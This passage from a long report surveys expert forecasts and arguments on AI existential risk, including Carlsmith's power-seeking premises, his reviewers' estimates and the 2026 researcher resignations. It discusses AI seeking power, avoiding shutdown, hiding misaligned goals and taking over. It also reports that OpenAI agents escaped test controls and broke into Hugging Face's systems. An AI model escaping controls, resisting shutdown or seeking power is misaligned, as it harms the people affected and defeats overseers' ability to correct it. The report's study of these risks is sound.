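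In a survey at the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics' main points were that killing everyone is very hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100. The worried group argued that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, that competition makes developers careless, and that humanity's survival depends on many separate things going right.

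A commenter on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out this last point, which may be the most important one. Suppose that five things must all go wrong to cause a catastrophe, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If five things must all go right to prevent one, with the same probabilities, the chance is about 97%. Both sides can multiply correctly and still reach opposite conclusions because they treat different outcomes as the default.

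The two groups started from different default assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so a sudden extinction would need an unusual chain of events. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. They also had more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did.

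Participants spent much of the project looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They and the organizers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on 33 of the most promising. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the testing organization METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, so such a finding would worry them. The worried group would be reassured if several years passed without one.

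Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points for a typical pair of opponents. Some questions would matter more to one person. The report describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to 3.4% if a certain event happened or lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. That change is large for the sceptic but would be hard to see on a chart that also showed the worried group.

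Different discoveries would lead each group to change its estimates. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about alignment research, such as whether it makes progress. The sceptics gave more weight to questions about new lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects would not change either group's estimates much.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants trusted their peers to respond to new evidence. That trust is reasonable, but it also means that members of a group may wait for one another, and that a change of opinion could spread without each person examining the evidence separately.

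### Where they agreed

The groups agreed more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The institute also asked about the next thousand years, and this question also included outcomes such as half the population dying or most people being miserable. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing at least one of the outcomes, and the worried group gave 40%.

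The two groups disagreed largely about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Not all participants would have considered that outcome bad, but the dates show how differently the groups imagined the pace of change after very capable AI arrives.

The sceptics' 30% supports the claim on the one-in-ten reading if "going badly" has no deadline and includes these other disasters. But if it means an existential catastrophe this century, their 0.12% clearly contradicts the claim. Several sceptics still considered the danger serious, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the tournament too, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

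### The continuing expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for forecasts over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also give forecasts. In early results, reported in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagreed about how fast.

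The panel forecast catastrophic risks in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' estimates of how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

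| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are very similar to those from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave this event 2.13% and AI experts gave it 12%. The tournament's two groups probably disagreed about more than the speed of progress, because the superforecasters' estimates stayed far below the experts' even when they assumed AGI. But the LEAP figures show that a broad group of experts thinks the risk over the whole century depends heavily on the speed of progress in the next few years.

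The median expert gives the one-in-ten figure only for the scenario in which progress is rapid. The question also leaves out a loss of control without mass deaths. To get an overall estimate, we would also need the probability of each scenario. Someone who considered rapid progress 25% likely and slow progress 75% likely, and used the medians in the table, would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The institute corrected its first report in 2025 after critics showed that it had misdescribed what respondents were predicting when they answered a question about these progress scenarios.

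Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. They seem to think that AI accidents are likely but that extinction is much less likely.

LEAP hasn't yet tested whether studying AI risk leads people to conclude that it will go badly, because its members aren't following a course of study. But it surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could at least distinguish changes of mind from changes in who answers.

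### Why months of debate changed so little

These results may mean that careful study doesn't by itself make people pessimistic. The eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read the arguments, questioned specialists, and could explain most of what the other side believed. After about two working weeks of this, their median estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points. Their responses count against the claim that nobody can look at AI risk in detail and stay below 10%.

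However, the institute had chosen the sceptics because they had spent months in the tournament without becoming worried. A superforecaster persuaded by the tournament to say 5% wouldn't have qualified. This selection by the organizers resembles self-selection, and it makes the sceptics look harder to persuade than superforecasters in general. The tournament is a fairer test in this respect, because its organizers didn't choose superforecasters for their opinions about AI, but its participants had much less time to spend on AI.

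The second reading is that the studies were too short, or that the participants' starting assumptions were too strong. Eighty hours is very little compared with the years a specialist spends on the subject. But if the arguments for high risk persuade people only after years, it is harder to tell how much of specialists' concern comes from the arguments and how much comes from social pressure or from unconvinced colleagues leaving the field.

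Some people change their minds much faster. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The audience's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% in one session. These people had chosen to attend and were already worried, and Soares helped run the survey. Still, newcomers to the subject were particularly likely to change their estimates, whereas Field's reading passages had only a small effect on researchers. Together, these results suggest that whether someone has already formed an opinion may matter more than how long they spend on the arguments.

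Strong starting assumptions can also keep people apart when they all respond sensibly to the same evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried specialist puts it at 20%, and both learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The specialist rises to 50%, but the sceptic rises only to about 0.5%, so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 50. To move the sceptic from 0.12% to 10%, the evidence would have to be more than 90 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

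One commenter on the collaboration thought the failure to persuade the superforecasters was strong evidence against the worried side. The commenter wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that these had not persuaded intelligent people with good forecasting records. The worried participants also had more to lose by changing their minds, because many had built careers around the risk.

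This is a fair point against the worried side's confidence, but failed persuasion is common in science whichever side is right. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. Only about 34% reported that anyone had changed their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the worried group, so failing to convince well-informed opponents is not enough to show that either side is wrong.

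## Written analyses and their reviewers

The participants in these debates often agreed about many of the steps towards a catastrophe but gave very different estimates of its overall probability. A written analysis can set out the steps one by one, so that readers can assign a probability to each and see where they disagree. The best-known analysis of this kind is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was working at Open Philanthropy when he wrote it.

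### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans. He then states six premises about what will happen by 2070. The probability he gives for each one assumes that all the earlier ones are true:

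| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
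| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets. He also thinks ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. Governments might respond to early disasters with bans and recalls, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

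Carlsmith calls his 5% highly unstable. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the same six premises, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology companies like his new employer are building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That statement has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

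The most detailed public estimate was therefore below one in ten at first, and its author later raised it above that. The increase doesn't clearly show that careful study causes worry, because he had already finished the report when he raised the number, and AI had also advanced in the meantime. He adds that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and that he expects this to distort his thinking in ways he can't fully correct.

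### Twelve readers of the same report

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft and published twelve of the reviews. An economist who studies AI also wrote one but didn't want it made public. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities for the premises and the conclusion, and offered to let reviewers question Carlsmith while they read.

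The last column of this table is each reviewer's overall estimate divided by their answer to premise 1. It shows roughly how worried they would be if they knew that such AI was coming by 2070.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | If premise 1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | over 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 84% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | 16% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 14% |
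| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 6% |
| David Wallace | 2% | 20% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

The twelve had all read a long and sympathetic account of the case for AI risk, but eight of them put the chance of this kind of catastrophe below 10%. Of the other four, two thought it more likely than not. The median is just under 3%, the mean is about 17%, and the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest.

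Some of the low estimates reflect doubts about timing rather than confidence that AI will be safe. Wallace, a philosopher, gave a 10% chance that such AI would be possible by 2070. If it is, his figures imply a higher chance of catastrophe than Carlsmith's do. Six of the twelve estimates in the last column are at least 10%. Some answers about timing have also aged badly. Aschenbrenner gave premise 1 a 25% chance, but his *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

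Apart from timing, reviewers disagreed most about premises 3 and 5. Thorstad put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his own answers to the other four, his overall estimate would have been about 0.7%.

Most of the other disagreements came from several moderate differences, which compound when the six probabilities are multiplied. Lifland's total is 75 times Garfinkel's, but the largest gap on any one premise was a factor of five, on premise 3 (75% compared with 15%). Lifland's probability was about 2.7 times Garfinkel's on premise 5, 2.2 times on premise 1, and less than twice as high on the rest.

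The reviews are a better test of what careful readers conclude than a survey of specialists, because the reviewers didn't volunteer. A philosopher who thinks the risk is one in five million is unlikely to be in such a survey, but he may agree to review a report. The reviewers also all read the same report, and most answered the same questions about its six premises, which removes much of the confusion about what each percentage means. The main exception is Soares, who gave probabilities for a shorter, three-premise version of the argument.

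Still, Open Philanthropy, which chose the reviewers, funds work on AI risk and probably approached people it knew or whose work it had read. It also told the reviewers that it would share their answers with Carlsmith by default, which might have made some of them politer. And twelve people are too few to give a reliable median.

Carlsmith's numbers may also have influenced the reviewers' numbers. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4 (80%, 40% and 65%), and three other reviewers also gave 80% for premise 2. We would expect this if reviewers started from Carlsmith's figures and changed them only where they had a definite objection. If they did, their answers would have been further from his, in either direction, had they answered before seeing his estimates. Answers given beforehand would also have shown whether reading the report made anyone more worried,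 which we can't learn from the published reviews.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, later put the same questions to 21 of them, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They wrote their reviews alone, challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the median answers:

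| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters accepted more of the technical argument than its author did. Multiplying the probabilities for the first three premises gives about 42% for them and 21% for him. But the last three multiply to 0.5% for them and about 25% for him. The superforecasters were more optimistic because they expected people to contain dangerous AI, and partly because they doubted that a world run by AI would be a catastrophe.

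That last doubt is about ethics more than forecasting, and Carlsmith says it makes him less inclined to defer to them on premise 6. But even if we replace their 40% with his 95%, multiplying their medians gives only about 0.5%.

The deadline matters more. When Good Judgment asked about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the median forecast was 6%. The assumption about AGI must explain some of the difference from 1%, but the extra 130 years presumably contribute too, since a system can stay under control for decades before escaping.

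Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing these results, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him and superforecasters are unproven on questions about distant decades. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. But he notes that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers have to make him less confident. Willingness to update in either direction is a good test of whether someone treats an expert panel as evidence, and it applies equally to sceptics who cite superforecasters when their numbers are low.

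### How multiplying can mislead

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares argues that Carlsmith's method is biased towards low answers, a mistake he calls the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who has no idea about any of the steps and answers 50% every time gets 12.5% for a three-step argument and 1.6% for a six-step one. The total then depends mainly on how many steps the writer has divided the argument into.

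A less obvious error is to treat steps that share a cause as if they were independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is careless about AI. If it is careless, each of four steps towards catastrophe goes wrong with probability 90%, and if it is careful, each goes wrong with probability 10%. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying 50% four times gives about 6%. The right answer is about 33%, which is half of 0.9⁴ plus a negligible amount from the careful case. Once the first step has gone wrong, humanity is probably careless, so the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 82%. People who don't imagine the first step going wrong vividly enough will keep their estimate for the second too close to 50%.

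The reviews show signs of this. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. The second gap is weaker evidence, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products even when everyone calculates correctly.

Carlsmith was aware of the problem. His appendix reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which still multiply to about 5%. He concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, so this isn't an independent check. The six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as a laboratory building dangerous AI out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. He would add only a percentage point or two for these.

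His main reply to Soares is that some claims really do require many things to happen, and objecting to the number of steps doesn't make them more likely. For example, the chance that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be tiny.

A story told in one piece can lead to the opposite error. Suppose an account of an AI takeover has eight steps, each 90% likely if the previous ones have happened. The whole story then has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of coming true, but a reader may think it probably will because each step seems almost certain. Carlsmith makes the related point that an argument with very few premises can hide how much it requires. He also says that his own scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this sort usually turn out wrong.

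But the method explains only a small part of the difference between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Using the same premises and arithmetic, the two disagreed by a factor of almost 17 because Soares thinks alignment is much harder and failure much more likely to be fatal.

### Where careful analyses disagree

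Soares disagrees with Carlsmith mainly about what happens after something goes wrong. Carlsmith expects smaller disasters first, which would give people time to react. Soares thinks that only a narrow range of ability would let an AI do $1 trillion of damage but not kill everyone, and that developers are likely to pass through this range quickly. His example is microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. A 90% complete design for such machines doesn't do 90% of the harm, so there might be little warning. He also doubts that people would use a warning well, since the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead governments to ban risky research on viruses.

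Carlsmith answers that technologies usually begin in crude form. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years to build one that could cross the Atlantic. But he and Soares agree that timing matters. Soares says his odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

In their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky put more weight on the difficulty of alignment. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and Soares and Yudkowsky argue that training won't reliably produce the goals developers want. One of their comparisons is with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith had already objected that evolution wasn't trying to avoid this outcome, whereas AI developers can watch for unwanted goals and change the training. That seems a fair reason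 not to treat the comparison as proof, but it offers little reassurance if developers can't tell which goals a system has.

In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel argued that the older arguments for AI risk often assume a sudden jump from weak AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. He also argued that they tend to treat making a system capable and giving it good goals as separate jobs, although in practice developers improve both together. For example, nobody would call a robot cleaner capable until it stopped smashing vases, so fixing that behavior is part of making it capable. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel similarly thought it plausible that developers could simply select systems that don't seek power, and he gave premise 3 a probability of only 15%. Carlsmith replies that the central worry never depended on sudden jumps, because powerful agents with bad goals would have reasons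 to disempower people even if AI improved gradually.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, published a list of gaps in the basic argument in 2022. She questioned whether advanced AI must pursue goals single-mindedly, and whether goals slightly different from ours would lead to disaster. She also doubted that superhuman intelligence would bring overwhelming power, because people owe much of their power to tools and cooperation. These objections apply to premises 2, 3 and 5. The usual reply to the second objection is that small errors in a goal become large when a system searches very hard for the best result. Trying for a good mark on a test leads a student to learn the subject, unless the student will do anything for the mark and steals the answers. Grace doubts that AI systems will search that hard, so this reply doesn't settle the disagreement.

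Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on premises 3 and 4. He accepts that power would help agents with many goals. But money would help him with many of his goals, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He argues that supporting Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Showing that they would be misaligned isn't enough, because a system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned but not dangerous.

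Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defenders of premise 4 often cite. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and it chooses whichever outcome it values most. If we shuffle the values among the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first in only a quarter of cases, so most possible sets of values lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Turner and his colleagues prove a much more general version of this result, and conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

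Thorstad responds with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown outcome with many harmless ones that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. With 97 of these and three rooms, 97% of shuffles lead the agent to retire to one of the harmless outcomes. If we trust this kind of counting, preventing AI takeover is absurdly easy, and if we don't, we can learn little about real systems from the original result either. Developers don't choose an AI's values by shuffling, just as most people don't refrain from robbery by chance.

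This objection is strong against the theorem but weaker against Carlsmith, who argues informally and tries to avoid treating AI systems as perfect maximizers. His premise 4 also requires only that *some* systems seek power. Premise 5 adds up the effects of all of them, so a thousand systems that each take a little too much control could be a problem even if none of them tries to rule the world. Thorstad tests the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would each seek power to a catastrophic degree.

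Thorstad's evidence from existing AI is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but not how a more capable system would act over months of work. He also notes that systems with bad goals may have reasons to hide them.

An argument can also fail without its conclusion being false. When we reject an argument, we go back to whatever we believed before we heard it. A reader who began by putting the risk at one in a million could end up with an estimate like the one in Thorstad's review. Someone who began at 10%, because creating minds cleverer than ours sounds dangerous, could accept all of his criticisms and stay fairly worried. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise criticizes the arguments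 without trying to prove that AI will be safe.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganize their work around it. They argue that companies and governments will adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will increasingly work at supervising it. They therefore reject premises 4 and 5 more than premise 1. Critics reply that AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. The dispute is partly about facts that will become clearer within years, such as how much control companies hand to AI systems before they understand them.

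Garfinkel, Grace and Thorstad know the arguments for high risk well enough to say which step they reject, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their doubts. They don't all reject the same step, so evidence for one objection doesn't necessarily support the others. Garfinkel's confidence in gradual correction, for example, could be misplaced even if Thorstad is right about the theorems.

### What gets written

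Most published analyses may conclude that AI is dangerous because worried people are more likely to write, not because most careful readers are worried. Suppose the twelve reviewers had written only if they chose to, and that all four with estimates of 10% or more did so, but only two of the other eight. Four of the six analyses would then support the one-in-ten claim, although only four of the twelve people who had studied the question agreed with it.

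The reviewers' later work partly fits this pattern. The three with the highest estimates later helped write widely read warnings. Soares co-wrote the 2025 book, and Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development may end in human extinction.

Thorstad is an obvious exception, and his example suggests why the bias has limits. Academic philosophers can build a career on showing that a famous argument fails, so they have more to gain from attacking the case for AI risk as it becomes more prominent. An engineer who reads Carlsmith's report and finds premise 5 far-fetched has less to gain from writing a rebuttal.

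Literature reviews can't fix this by themselves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines the case for misaligned power-seeking, relates each of its claims to Carlsmith's premises, and finds the evidence worrying but inconclusive. It is now three years old and isn't a systematic review, in which researchers search by fixed rules and include everything that qualifies. Even a perfect systematic review would cover only what people had chosen to write, so it would miss the engineer's doubts.

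Commissioned reviews come closer to solving the problem because the funder asks reviewers for their doubts. A funder could improve on Open Philanthropy's version by choosing a few hundred reviewers at random from a list of qualified people. It could also give half of them Carlsmith's report and the other half an equally long sceptical one, as with the two rival courses described earlier.

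## Researchers who changed their minds or spoke out

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their estimates only once, so we can't tell whether reading it changed their minds. Several well-known researchers have described changing their minds. Their accounts are like case reports in medicine. If a doctor reports that a patient developed a rash after taking a new drug, we learn that the drug may cause rashes, but not how often.

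### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak freely. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were decades away, but no longer did. Part of his reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it all, which human brains can't do. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about his dispute with the head of the chip company Nvidia, he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10% and raised the figure a year later.

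Hinton also now thinks the danger is closer. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, as reported in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He still doesn't consider himself a doomer. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* interview, he says AI could lead to a wonderful future, though people might have been better off never developing it.

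Bengio gives a similar reason for his change. In a talk quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said researchers had thought human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but it "might be just in a few years". In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition concluded that the systems now in use can't take control of humanity.

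Both men became worried mainly because AI had improved faster than they expected. That is a sensible reason to change one's mind, but it doesn't quite fit the cause claim, that studying the risk makes people worried. LeCun watched the same progress and stayed unworried. Eliezer Yudkowsky fits the claim better. He at first believed that AI would be friendly, as the Los Angeles Times notes, and he came to believe the opposite while working on the question, long before systems like ChatGPT existed.

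### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, and was not a risk specialist. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person, "and gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that many senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

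Coxon feared future systems. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and said he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the estimate was his own, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from today's models low.

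Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This would support the cause claim if people become more worried as they learn more at work. But disagreement about AI's dangers was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so its most senior staff may have been the most worried from the start. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers with more years in their field were slightly less worried.

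On 9 September the BBC asked Hinton whether he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his answer as "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He called it very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%, but said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The same day, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano had joined its nonprofit board. In a statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano wrote that he now believed there was "a meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He cited the recent speed of progress, the continuing difficulty of alignment, and incidents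 in which AI agents had behaved in ways their developers didn't intend. In July, for example, OpenAI agents had escaped the controls on a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In the lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano said an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because people wouldn't develop AI that way, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

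This 50% estimate is more comparable to one Christiano gave in 2023, when he said the chance of AI takeover would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. His other 2023 figures, 15% and 22%, are less comparable because they allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover. His view of the timing clearly changed. In a podcast that Zvi discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" had become a severe one within 6–12 months. Zvi comments that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

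People can raise their estimate of catastrophe because they expect superhuman AI sooner, even if they haven't become more pessimistic about AI itself. Suppose a researcher always gives catastrophe a 20% chance if superhuman AI is built. When she thinks such AI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, her estimate of catastrophe in that period is about 2%. If she later raises the 10% to 60%, her estimate becomes 12%, which moves her from below one in ten to above it.

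Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was among the sceptics who replied quickly. He accepted that Coxon could report what people at the companies believe. But in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he doubts that their technical skill makes them experts on how the world works, including how wars are fought. He says he has never seen any of them explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

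The usual answer to Marcus's objection is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. This is a good answer if AI will be that much better than people at gaining power, but that is part of what Marcus disputes. His objection is also stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of a permanent loss of control. Christiano mainly warned about loss of control, which needn't kill everyone.

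Others objected to using percentages at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Hinton and Christiano largely agree with Gold about the numbers. Hinton has called such estimates a "wild guess", and Christiano says that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. Hinton still defends giving a number. He says that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, and that he uses the number to convey that the danger is serious, not to make a prediction.

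### Researchers who became less worried

Bengio's opinion has moved in both directions. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He credited his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. He had found what he considered a promising technical solution, whereas three years earlier he had seen none. He was still worried, since his warning to the House of Commons came two months later.

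The best record of people becoming less worried is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates, often because governments had begun to take the risk seriously, and none raised them. Most of the group were still very worried afterwards. Neither Bengio nor this study provides an example of someone who worked on AI risk for years and then decided it was negligible.

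Researchers who become less worried about AI risk may be rare, or just hard to find. A researcher who resigns in fear makes the news, while one whose risk estimate gradually falls from 30% to 3% may change jobs without telling anyone why. Nobody seems to have systematically collected accounts of both kinds, so the small number of public accounts of lowered concern is weak evidence that few people become less worried. In the one small study that would have recorded changes in both directions, specialists' concern fell more often than it rose.

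Even a complete collection would be easy to misread because, as with the philosophers of religion, the number of converts to each side depends partly on how many people started on the other side.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics have suggested several ways talk of extinction could help an AI company. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls it "criti-hype", criticism that depends on hype and adds to it, because a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. The investor Michael Burry, cited in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, suspects that companies want to raise their valuations before going public, or to hide slowing progress. Some cynics think the largest companies want regulations that would keep out competitors. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory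 council, told Gulf News that the scenarios are "sci-fi" and help the companies recruit.

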